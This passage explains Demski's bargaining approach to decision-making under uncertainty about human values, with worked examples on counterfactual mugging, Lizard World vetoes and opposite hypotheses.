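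With equally nosy neighbors, the fair prior gives rainbow-world a weight of 9/19, or about 0.474. Making what people value is then worth 9/19 × 100 + 10/19 × 90, or about 94.7. Always making rainbows is worth 9/19 × 200, the same amount. Every policy ties at these weights, so maximizing by the fair prior would not exclude always making rainbows; only the bargaining rule does. By the honest prior, avoiding that policy lowers expected utility by 5 units.

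The result also depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. In the original counterfactual mugging, if "Omega's coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying gains it an expected $4,950, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying would cost the tails negotiator $100 compared with the fallback of refusing, so the agent refuses. Demski suggests raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability to make the division matter less, but this wouldn't help here, because the tails negotiator would still lose $100.

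If Lizard World counts as a separate hypothesis, its negotiator can block payment to Omega, because it gets the full reward R under the fallback of refusing and would lose R if the agent paid. This is true even if Lizard World has a probability of one in a million and R is only $10,000, although the original prior would favour paying by a wide margin. Demski had hoped that bargaining would justify giving little to such greedy possibilities, but it can give them a veto when the fallback is an updating agent's policy.

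Demski points out that the rule also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Whatever one negotiator gains, the other loses, so neither can gain if both must do at least as well as the fallback. At least one factor in the product is then zero, so the rule scores every such policy the same as the fallback, even one that would greatly help every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy can help one hypothesis without hurting another. Demski suggests that the agent might instead serve a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include what people really value, though somebody would still have to decide which hypotheses to leave out.
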